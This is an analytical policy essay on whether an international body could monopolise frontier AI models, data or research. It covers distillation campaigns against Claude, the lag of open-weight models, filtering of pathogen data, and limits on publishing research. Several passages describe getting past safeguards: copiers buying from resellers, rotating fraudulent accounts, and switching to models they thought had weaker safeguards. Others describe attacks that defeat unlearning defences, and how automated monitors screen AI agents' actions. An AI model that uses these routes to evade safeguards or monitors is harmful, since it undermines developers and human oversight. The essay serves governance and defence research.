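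A customer can use distillation to copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but secretly distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic noticed the largest campaign, by MiniMax, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it could start learning from the improvements soon after their release.

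The company's September report described campaigns by seven developers. The table gives its counts next to those from February.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
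| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | None | No count | |

The rows cover different periods, so they aren't a fair ranking of the companies. Anthropic also got better at detecting these campaigns during the year, which may explain some of the increase.

The American government makes similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and says the practice began by late 2024. It says that in late 2025 Alibaba used answers from Claude and GPT-5 to improve its own models, and that MiniMax used several American models to improve its M2. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says it greatly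 shortens their development time.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 several months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a model learned from them. Good evidence shows large-scale copying, but there is little public evidence of how far behind these developers would be without it.

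Developers have tried to make copying harder. Anthropic bans suspicious accounts, asks some customers to prove who they are, and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Copiers have responded by buying access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and by opening new accounts to replace banned ones. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. An international body would have trouble stopping such purchases, because the original customer may have done nothing wrong.

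A monopoly on frontier models would have one advantage over competing companies because it could protect every model equally well. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

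### How far behind the open models are

The body would presumably keep the weights of its best models secret, but it couldn't stop an outside developer from publishing the weights of a similar model. The time that open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a useful guide to how long its lead might last.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each major open-weight model, the lag at release is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

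Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on November 4, 2026, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The lag keeps growing until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date. Earlier lags at release show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

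Other measurements give a longer lag. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, Tom's Hardware reported. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model for cyber abilities.

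| What the researchers measured | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General score, at release in November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| General score, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Forecasts from a single index can be badly wrong. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would disappear on that date. It then repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout. Dborin rightly doubted the first result. On 3 December, Raschka's measurement on a related index still showed a lag of three months.

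These figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider. Most people who download the largest open models lack the machines to run them. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The need for powerful hardware helps control criminals, but is much less useful for controlling states or large companies.

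The lag would probably be longer under a monopoly that sold no access to its models, because followers would have nothing new to copy. If the monopoly sold access as companies do now, a reasonable first estimate is that it could keep a lead of three to seven months over a determined outsider. The monopoly's larger training runs might add some months.

The Intelsat project would also have to keep lowering its threshold as methods improved. Otherwise, any company could soon lawfully build a model as capable as one now above the threshold and publish the weights.

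Governments would also find it hard to ban open-weight models that people already use. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article in @IT on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that in July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of the week. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% at the start of 2025 to 63% in early July 2026.

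### Limited access in 2026

Private companies have already tried keeping a frontier model from the general public. Anthropic gives only selected users access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which are more capable than the models it sells widely. In September, Anthropic said that all the copying campaigns it had found since February targeted its generally available models, and that it had seen no attempts to copy either Mythos model.

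This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one company over a few months, and Anthropic could report only the attempts it noticed. Copiers may also have ignored Mythos because other good models were easier to access. They would have more reason to try to copy a restricted model if it were the only frontier model in the world.

Anyone in a supported country can buy Fable, but its safeguards seem to have protected its cyber abilities from Zhipu. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 and used it to train Kimi K3. The safeguards may be one reason why open models are further behind closed ones in cyber abilities than in general abilities. Another may be that closed developers have worked harder on cyber abilities.

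Restrictions can also shut out people who need help. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, its staff tried to use closed frontier models for the defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT, Hugging Face then used GLM, Zhipu's open-weight model, instead. Under a successful monopoly, it would have had no comparable model available unless the body running the monopoly had already approved it as a user.

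The body would have to add users carefully, because each one is another possible source of leaks. Anthropic has announced that it is extending Project Glasswing, its access programme for selected organisations, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. An international body would get requests for access from many more governments, hospitals and companies, and most of these applicants would be harmless. Ho and colleagues see a similar problem with their proposed Collaborative, which could help poor countries only by giving them real access, but might spread dangerous technology by doing so.

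MAGIC would address this by sharing discoveries instead of models. A new drug reveals very little about the system that found it, so the body could give the formula to every member. But doctors who want questions answered and companies that want software repaired need to use a model, and their use produces the kind of data needed to copy it.

The Intelsat plan carries more of this risk because it relies on cheap access to persuade other countries not to train their own frontier models. Under its draft treaty, a country keeps its good standing if it stays below the compute threshold and avoids cyberattacks and other aggression. A company that paid for access, trained a smaller model on the answers and published the weights would seem to break neither condition.

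## Exclusive control of training data

Full proposals for an international monopoly over training data are rare. MAGIC, the IOCCR and the Intelsat project would all control chips or large training runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues would also start with the supply of advanced chips. They mention data only as an extra precaution, suggesting that their international body might keep secret how it selects training data and which tasks it uses to train its models.

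Other researchers want to govern AI through data without giving one body all of it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises rules aimed at the largest models and proposes considering models and data together, so that existing laws on sensitive data could apply. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, list 15 ways to use data to oversee frontier AI. A complete data monopoly would go much further than these proposals, because outsiders could not get an adequate substitute for the body's datasets.

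### Why data is hard to take away

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that many people can use a dataset at once, that its owner often can't stop others from using it, that copying it costs almost nothing, and that AI models can increasingly generate more data.

A training set is also small enough to hide. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 550 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. At about four characters per token, that is 2.2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and the drives for a dataset thirty times as large would fit in a suitcase.

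Much of the most useful text has already spread. Open Future (2025), a European think tank, says that most generative models of recent years are built on the content of the entire open web. To make that text exclusive, the body would have to find every copy that developers, universities and archives have kept. It would also have to deal with finished models, which memorise some of their training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 by making it depart from its usual behaviour.

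Private data can still give a developer an advantage. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) consider data and computing power the industry's decisive assets. They borrow the term "quasi-essential facility" from competition law to describe something a rival can do without, but only by offering a less attractive product. They also cite a contrary view that start-ups can get enough data from open sources and data markets, and that a small model trained on the right data may outperform a larger one.

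Exclusive control of a quasi-essential resource isn't enough for an international monopoly that aims to stop outsiders from building a frontier model. An outsider with inferior data might still build one a little later or with more chips.

### Which data the body could withhold

| Kind of data | Who has it now | Could one body get exclusive control? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Developers, universities and archives, in many copies | Not of text that others have already collected |
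| Licensed archives | Publishers and their customers | Only of material they haven't yet sold |
| Government and health records | Public agencies, hospitals and insurers | Of their use in training, if governments agree |
| New laboratory measurements | Nobody, until someone makes them | Until another laboratory repeats the work |
| Records of how people use AI | Companies that run the models, and some customers | Largely, if the body also runs the only frontier models |
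| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Developers and their suppliers | Of its own tasks, but outsiders can write others |

Many website owners no longer let AI developers collect their text, a trend that *Consent in Crisis* (2024) describes as a rapid decline of the data commons. The body could go further and buy exclusive rights to new text. Outsiders would then lack text about recent events and discoveries, but they could still teach a model language and general knowledge from the text they already have.

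Exclusive rights to an archive would be expensive, because a publisher that could license it to ten developers would want roughly the price of ten licences to license it to only one. Even then, earlier customers might keep their copies, depending on their contracts.

Health records are a better candidate because most of them have never been public. But hospitals need them to treat patients, so the body could never be their only holder. At most, it could be the only authority that can permit training on them. Developers can probably also build a general-purpose frontier model without these records, in which case withholding them would mainly slow medical AI.

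New laboratory measurements are the training data that an organization is most likely to control exclusively, because whoever pays for an experiment can keep the results secret from the start. That control would last until a rival with similar equipment repeated the experiment, which might take years if the work was difficult.

Records of how people use AI help developers learn which answers are useful and where a model fails. The company that runs a model routinely collects these records, except where some customers' contracts forbid it to train on their conversations or keep them for long. The body would get the records as a result of a monopoly over models, so they could hardly be the basis for one.

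Reinforcement-learning tasks, the remaining kind of training data, may now matter most because post-training is becoming more important. A task might be to repair a faulty program, with a grader to score the model's attempts. Good tasks are valuable, and developers can keep them secret. However, anyone who has a program and a set of tests for it can start to build a task and a grader. A ban on outsiders making their own would have to distinguish AI training from ordinary software testing.

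### Data that models make

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. A model might write a thousand programming problems and several solutions to each. The developer then runs the solutions and trains on the ones that work, without having to collect any data. Distillation works similarly, using a stronger model to generate the data.

Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data may undermine controls on data and compute, and may help malicious actors. Someone who can't get a dataset may be able to generate a substitute with an open-weight model. This uses inference compute, which would not count toward a threshold based only on training compute.

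Synthetic data is most useful where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and much of mathematics. It is a poor substitute for measurements of nature that nobody has made. A model can write any amount of text about a new virus, but someone still has to find out how the virus behaves in a living cell. Synthetic data therefore weakens control over text and training tasks much more than control over laboratory measurements.

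### Removing dangerous material before training

Control looks more practical if it covers only the small amount of data that could help someone make a weapon. For this to work, a model trained without that data must continue to lack the information in it, even if users try to add it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with several models of 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. In place of actual weapons secrets, they used published biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, such as which viruses transfer genes efficiently into cells.

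The filter first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, then sent any document with two or more of them to a small language model that could distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training set.

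An existing multiple-choice exam was a poor test because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

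The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 24,453 threat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The models showed substantial resistance. Earlier defences, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, usually failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, failed even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

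O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when given the summary containing the answer, much better than they did without it. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the way a model processes harmful text. But no combination of defences held when the team both retrained a model and gave it the summaries.

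Filtering dangerous text out of training data is most useful when the text is also hard to find elsewhere. If it is easy to find, a user can paste it into the model, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a user could read it without AI.

The experiments provide another reason to restrict the data. Retraining a model took little computing, but the exam and its accompanying documents had cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting good data could become an attacker's main obstacle, especially since a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. They don't know how much effort it would take to make an effective collection.

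These results may not carry over to frontier models. The tested models could handle only text, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to do laboratory work. A much more capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in few documents. In other studies, models trained on fewer toxic documents were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Filtering would probably also be less effective at preventing hacking, because much of that skill comes from ordinary programming.

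The team also tried to mislead the models by having Claude rewrite the threat-related documents with false information and mixing the rewritten versions into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering. Training the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores, perhaps because exposure to the subject helped them guess answers from clues in the questions.

### Grading biological data by risk

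Filtering depends on a willing developer. To stop an unwilling one, somebody has to withhold the data.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* by the law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Almost all other data would stay open, and governments would regularly review the restrictions. The framework has five levels, from 0 to 4. It draws on genetic privacy rules and on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, as Bloomfield discussed with Lawfare, an American legal and security publication.

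The levels depend on what the data could enable an AI model to do, rather than on which pathogen they describe. A virus's genome might therefore get a lower level than measurements of how each mutation affects the virus's spread. This is more sensible than restricting all data about a frightening virus, but someone has to predict what a dataset would add to a model. Researchers could train small models with and without the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and hope that the results hold for larger models.

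Jaime Yassif, of the security organisation NTI, says nobody has yet settled how broad such restrictions need to be. They might cover only data linked to human pathogens, or a much wider range of biology. Chemistry has the same difficulty. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. Drug companies need to know what makes a molecule toxic to avoid it, and withholding that information would make medicines less safe.

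Controls on data also require controls on the AI tools trained on that data, because a person who was refused a dataset could otherwise use a model trained on it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for these tools, criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, and ways to verify that users meet them.

None of this requires a single international holder, but national restrictions would leave gaps. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote an estimate that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses. A laboratory in one of those countries could lawfully publish measurements that others had withheld. An international body could set common levels and store the most dangerous data for countries without secure storage. It would need very good security because the data would be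 easy to copy. The 24,453 documents in the experiment come to only about 0.6 gigabytes of plain text.

### What a central store would cost

Any restriction will also catch harmless work. In the smaller dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used near the end of training, the list of terms alone removed 9.4% of the documents, compared with 5% when the second check was added. A body that relied on simple rules might withhold nearly twice as much as a more careful one, and scientists would have to apply for access to the extra documents.

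Delays would be most harmful in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, examines how the proposed levels would have worked in the first days of the outbreak. Vaccine developers began with the virus's published genome, so even a short wait for approval could have done serious harm. The body could suspend its rules in an emergency, but officials would have to recognise the emergency while they still knew little about the disease.

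Organising data better might recover some of the lost time. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data are scattered among incompatible collections, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. A scientist with one approval for many compatible datasets might work faster than one who has to negotiate with each owner, and this advantage doesn't depend on anyone having exclusive control.

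Putting health records from many countries in one place would also make a single theft far more damaging. Even if nobody broke in, a model trained on the records might reveal some of them to its users.

Access to a central data store would probably be unequal. Large universities and companies can afford staff to handle applications for access, and data are of limited use to a country without the chips to train on them. The store could therefore collect data from everyone and mostly benefit the few places that can train leading models.

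The people and countries that supplied the data would have reason to object. India is paying for its own models and computing to depend less on foreign providers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Under a data monopoly, it would have to ask an outside body for permission to use text in its own languages. In a similar dispute in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

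### Conditional access through a data trust

A data trust manages data on behalf of the people or institutions that supply it and lets others use it on agreed conditions. It can protect sensitive data without trying to deny data to everyone else.

| | Data monopoly | Data trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the data | Only the body | The trust and its contributors |
| Who sets the conditions | The body | The contributors, through the trust |
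| Someone else collects similar data | A violation | Allowed |
| Main purpose | To stop outsiders from building certain models | To let outsiders use data safely |

*The Data Station* (2020) describes a technical design that could support a trust. Users run their work inside the station, where each dataset has its own rules about who may use it and what they may make from it. A group of hospitals could, for example, allow researchers to train a model that predicts strokes but not a chatbot. The station records which data contributed to each result, so if a patient withdraws consent, it can remove the patient's records and the products made from them. But it can't recall a model that someone has already taken out, so the most dangerous data, and any model trained on them, would have to stay inside.

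The five controls that Hausenloy and colleagues consider most neglected would also suit a world with many data owners:

- Owners could hide unusual strings of text, called canary tokens, in their datasets. If a model reproduced one, its developer had probably trained on that dataset without permission.
- Developers could filter dangerous material out of their training data.
- Developers and data sellers could have to report what their datasets contain.
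- Holders could improve security for their datasets and for the methods they use to generate data.
- Data sellers could have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

Some of these controls are weaker than others. A careful thief could search for the canary tokens and delete them, and a secret military project wouldn't file reports. Checks on customers look more useful, because an order for specialised pathogen data may reveal a project before any training begins.

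O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with conditional access. A company could filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, but the model would lack the knowledge to give them to an anonymous customer. The company would have to keep the database secure, because anyone who stole it could supply the same text to an open-weight model.

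## Exclusive control of frontier research

A body that controlled chips, models or data would still become less effective if outsiders kept finding better methods. The central estimates of efficiency gains range from threefold to twentyfold a year, so a number of chips that is harmless today could become dangerous after a few years of research. The body could respond by taking control of the research as well.

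An international monopoly could control frontier research in three ways. It could have the sole right to do certain research. It could keep its results secret, though outsiders might lawfully rediscover them. Or it could employ nearly everyone able to do the work, though its control would last only until people left or others learned the same skills. The MAGIC proposal combines all three.

### Why the 1946 authority would have studied bombs

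The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), reserved only one field of research, atomic explosives, for its Atomic Development Authority. Baruch kept this rule in his speech to the United Nations, proposing to give the authority the "sole and exclusive right" to do such research.

The board gave research on atomic explosives to the Authority, even though the Authority's purpose was to rid the world of atomic bombs. The board thought a complete ban on this research would be hard to enforce. It also thought a ban would be dangerous, because the weapons were new and nobody knew what else was possible. If each country did its own research, the countries would be rivals again.

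The board also wanted the Authority to be able to recognise violations. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 were enormous and used a great deal of power. The board warned that no law of nature required a secret plant to look similar, though inspectors might have expected it to. The text that the State Department offered as the basis for discussion required the controlling agency to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. Baruch went further and wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge.

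Neither text treated leadership as a reason to stop other people's research. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report recommended that universities, companies and governments do as much of the research as possible, and called it unwise to exclude outside experts even from the dangerous work. The Authority's scientists would visit national laboratories as both colleagues and inspectors, and learn of new developments through their normal work.

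The board could be this generous because the Authority would own the uranium. A physicist who thought of a better bomb would still have had no material to build it with. An AI body has no material that would stay scarce for as long, so it has more reason to restrict the research itself.

The plan had a weakness in its timing. According to the Nuclear Museum, the organisation would not need to know how to build a bomb until the last stage, when it took over research on explosives. Until then, the American government would have known more about bombs than the inspectors. An AI body would have the same problem at the start, since the leading companies would know more than it did. It could catch up only if they handed over their methods or staff, which they would probably want to do last.

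### MAGIC's rules for its scientists

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes strict secrecy at the consortium's single facility. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives, and each would know only part of the research. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison, and people who left could not work on similar AI projects.

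The facility would also vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, including those in member countries. The proposal suggests that many countries could join the ban on outside development while only a few people took part in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore support work they could not examine.

The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its purpose was kept from the public until 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design at the time. Dividing research into compartments limits what one spy can take, but some people have to understand how the parts fit together, and a spy among them could reveal more.

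The rule against joining similar projects would also be hard to enforce abroad. A former employee who moved to a country outside the agreement would bring years of experience with them, and the body could not sue them in that country's courts.

### A treaty that restricts research for everyone

Scher and colleagues propose a ban rather than a monopoly. Their treaty would restrict some research for every member, and no international laboratory would carry on with it. The restricted research includes:

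- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
- methods of spreading training over many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
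- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify this research as either "banned", which governments would prevent, or "controlled", which they would monitor. Members also could not fund, teach, host or publish banned work. This would cover a company in one country that hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

Steady gains in efficiency are one reason for the restrictions. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which might give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain, might need so few chips that counting them would be useless. The list also includes more efficient chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

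The treaty relies mostly on people to detect violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked on related ones, track where these researchers were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. MAGIC would need a similar exception, or its secrecy rules might silence the people best placed to report that it was breaking its mandate.

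Inspectors would also look for signs of forbidden research in permitted training runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had done restricted research.

How practical the interviews would be depends on how many people the officials would have to follow. Scher and colleagues give these rough estimates.

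| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is based partly on the 2,708 contributors named for six AI models, with an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. It is a crude estimate, but it suggests that officials could know most of the leading researchers by name.

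An international body could also hire frontier researchers. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about 0.5% of the world's annual spending on AI infrastructure. Governments have done similar things. The United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, and the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But hiring today's researchers would do little to stop others from replacing them, since millions of people already know enough to start learning the field.

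Small projects are the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unseen. Even conventional research may need little computing power. Half the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and the treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. To detect research of that size, officials would have to depend on interviews and informers.

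### Three hard cases

The 1946 board could judge most activities by physical facts, such as how much bomb material a reactor could make. But the danger of a research idea depends on what it does when tried on a large model, which a reviewer has to guess beforehand.

Under the treaty, a research division with a representative from every member country would interpret the rules. The head of the technical body could immediately change which research is forbidden if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

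*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes how the consortium's own safety research could also make models stronger. The consortium's researchers might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody understands. That would be safer because less of the system would be a mystery, but someone could apply the same technique to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

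MAGIC would vet such a method before sharing it. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the method would probably count as restricted research. One possible condition for ending the treaty is that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has been solving problems successfully for years. If the best alignment methods also improve capabilities, the treaty would hold back research that could allow it to end. Putting these methods in the "controlled" class would help, as long as the reviewers could keep the results from spreading.

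A more efficient training method can be hard to classify, even though the treaty names it. The treaty also encourages research on particular applications, such as medicine and robotics, and a method invented for one of those may work elsewhere. The transformer was first designed for machine translation, so a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved it as a translation project. Small tests might not have helped the reviewer either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the training run.

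**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. It is not on the treaty's list, and MAGIC expects people outside the facility to do it. It can still be harmful, because a researcher who learns which parts of a model matter most to its performance may also learn how to build a cheaper one. The larger problem for outsiders would be access, since they could study open-weight models, but their findings might not hold for the body's own model, the one people would most need to understand.

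A sensible rule would probably allow interpretability research and require review only of results that clearly reduce the computing power needed. It would miss some dangerous findings, but a stricter rule would have to cover a large part of computer science.

### Less checking and less variety

Secrecy would slow outsiders most if they depended on the body's discoveries. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret and open-weight developers still follow within months, partly by training on the leading models' answers. Secret methods would therefore protect the body's lead best if it also kept its models private.

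Outsiders couldn't find the body's mistakes if its research were secret. In 1946, public discussion of the board's report raised the doubts about denatured fuel. In June, Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denatured fuel as a safety measure. If the board's reasoning had stayed secret, those doubts might have surfaced only after the reactors were built.

AI research also needs critics like the reader whose objection led Scher to recalculate his efficiency estimate. An error in a secret safety test could matter far more than one in that estimate, and fewer people might be looking for it. The body could bring in outside reviewers under its secrecy rules, but they could not publish their criticisms, and the public would have to take the body's word that it had listened to them.

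A single programme could also more easily share dangerous results among its own teams, avoid duplicated work and halt all the research at once. MAGIC's compartments would reduce some of these advantages, because scientists coordinate less well when they can't discuss their work.

The loss of variety could be more serious. Suppose five teams with independent ideas each have a 20% chance of solving a safety problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one director makes all five teams use the same idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 20%. Real teams are never fully independent, so the true difference would be smaller.

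A monopoly could preserve some variety by funding rival teams. MAGIC's alternative design, a small network of laboratories, would give each laboratory its own scientific direction. But all of them would still depend on the same body for money, computing power and permission to continue, so a researcher with an unpopular idea could not take it elsewhere.

### Publication limits and "born secret"

Any limit on research has to stop people from sharing their findings, which in the United States is a free speech issue under the First Amendment. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that software is like speech, so regulating it could raise constitutional concerns there and similar ones in other countries.

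The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It restricts all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless officials decide that publication is safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government secrets.

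Nobody knows whether government-imposed secrecy of this kind is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case as moot after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The case also shows a practical limit on secrecy, since a court order against one publisher does little once another has printed the same thing.

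Scher and colleagues cite several narrower American laws that the treaty could draw on:

- Export rules can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States.
- Under a 1951 law, government agencies can order inventors to keep a patent application secret, and they have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography.
- Arms-export rules held back the private use of encryption until 1996.

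These laws mostly deal with exports and patents. A ban on publishing better ways to train AI would affect a much larger group of people, many of whom have never worked with secrets. It would also be harder to justify than the rules on hydrogen bombs, because the same research might also improve a search engine. A court might still accept a narrow ban if the government could show a specific and serious danger.

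As a more limited first step, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments restrict the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A government can stop funding a line of work without forbidding anyone to discuss it. That would discourage universities but have little effect on companies that pay for their own research. If American courts struck down a publication ban, researchers in the United States could lawfully publish what their Chinese colleagues could not, which the two governments would find hard to reconcile with a treaty.

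### When AI does the research

Most of these rules assume that scientists do the research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how far this is still true in its own work. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that the company rated its research and development tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task.

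By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, six times Scher and colleagues' estimate of the total technical staff at the top AI companies.

Anthropic's index is a prototype that nobody outside the company has confirmed. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method for measuring this, and that using AI to judge work done by AI has its own risks. The figures also measure shares of work, not the speed of research. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but people still make the decisions that limit the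 pace, research may not go much faster.

Even so, the treaty's methods of detection would probably need to change. Tracking employment would tell an official little about 30,000 agents, and offers of asylum wouldn't apply to them. Records of what the agents do would be more useful. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. The monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions analysed in August, or about one in 47,000. An inspector could learn more about a laboratory's work from such records than from any interview.

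But the inspector would need AI to read the transcripts. A second system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, which Business Today puts at one or two in every 1,000. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. About 50 of these reach a person. An international body would have to trust its own AI to find forbidden research in the transcripts that no person sees. A government with a secret project would keep no records for that AI to read.

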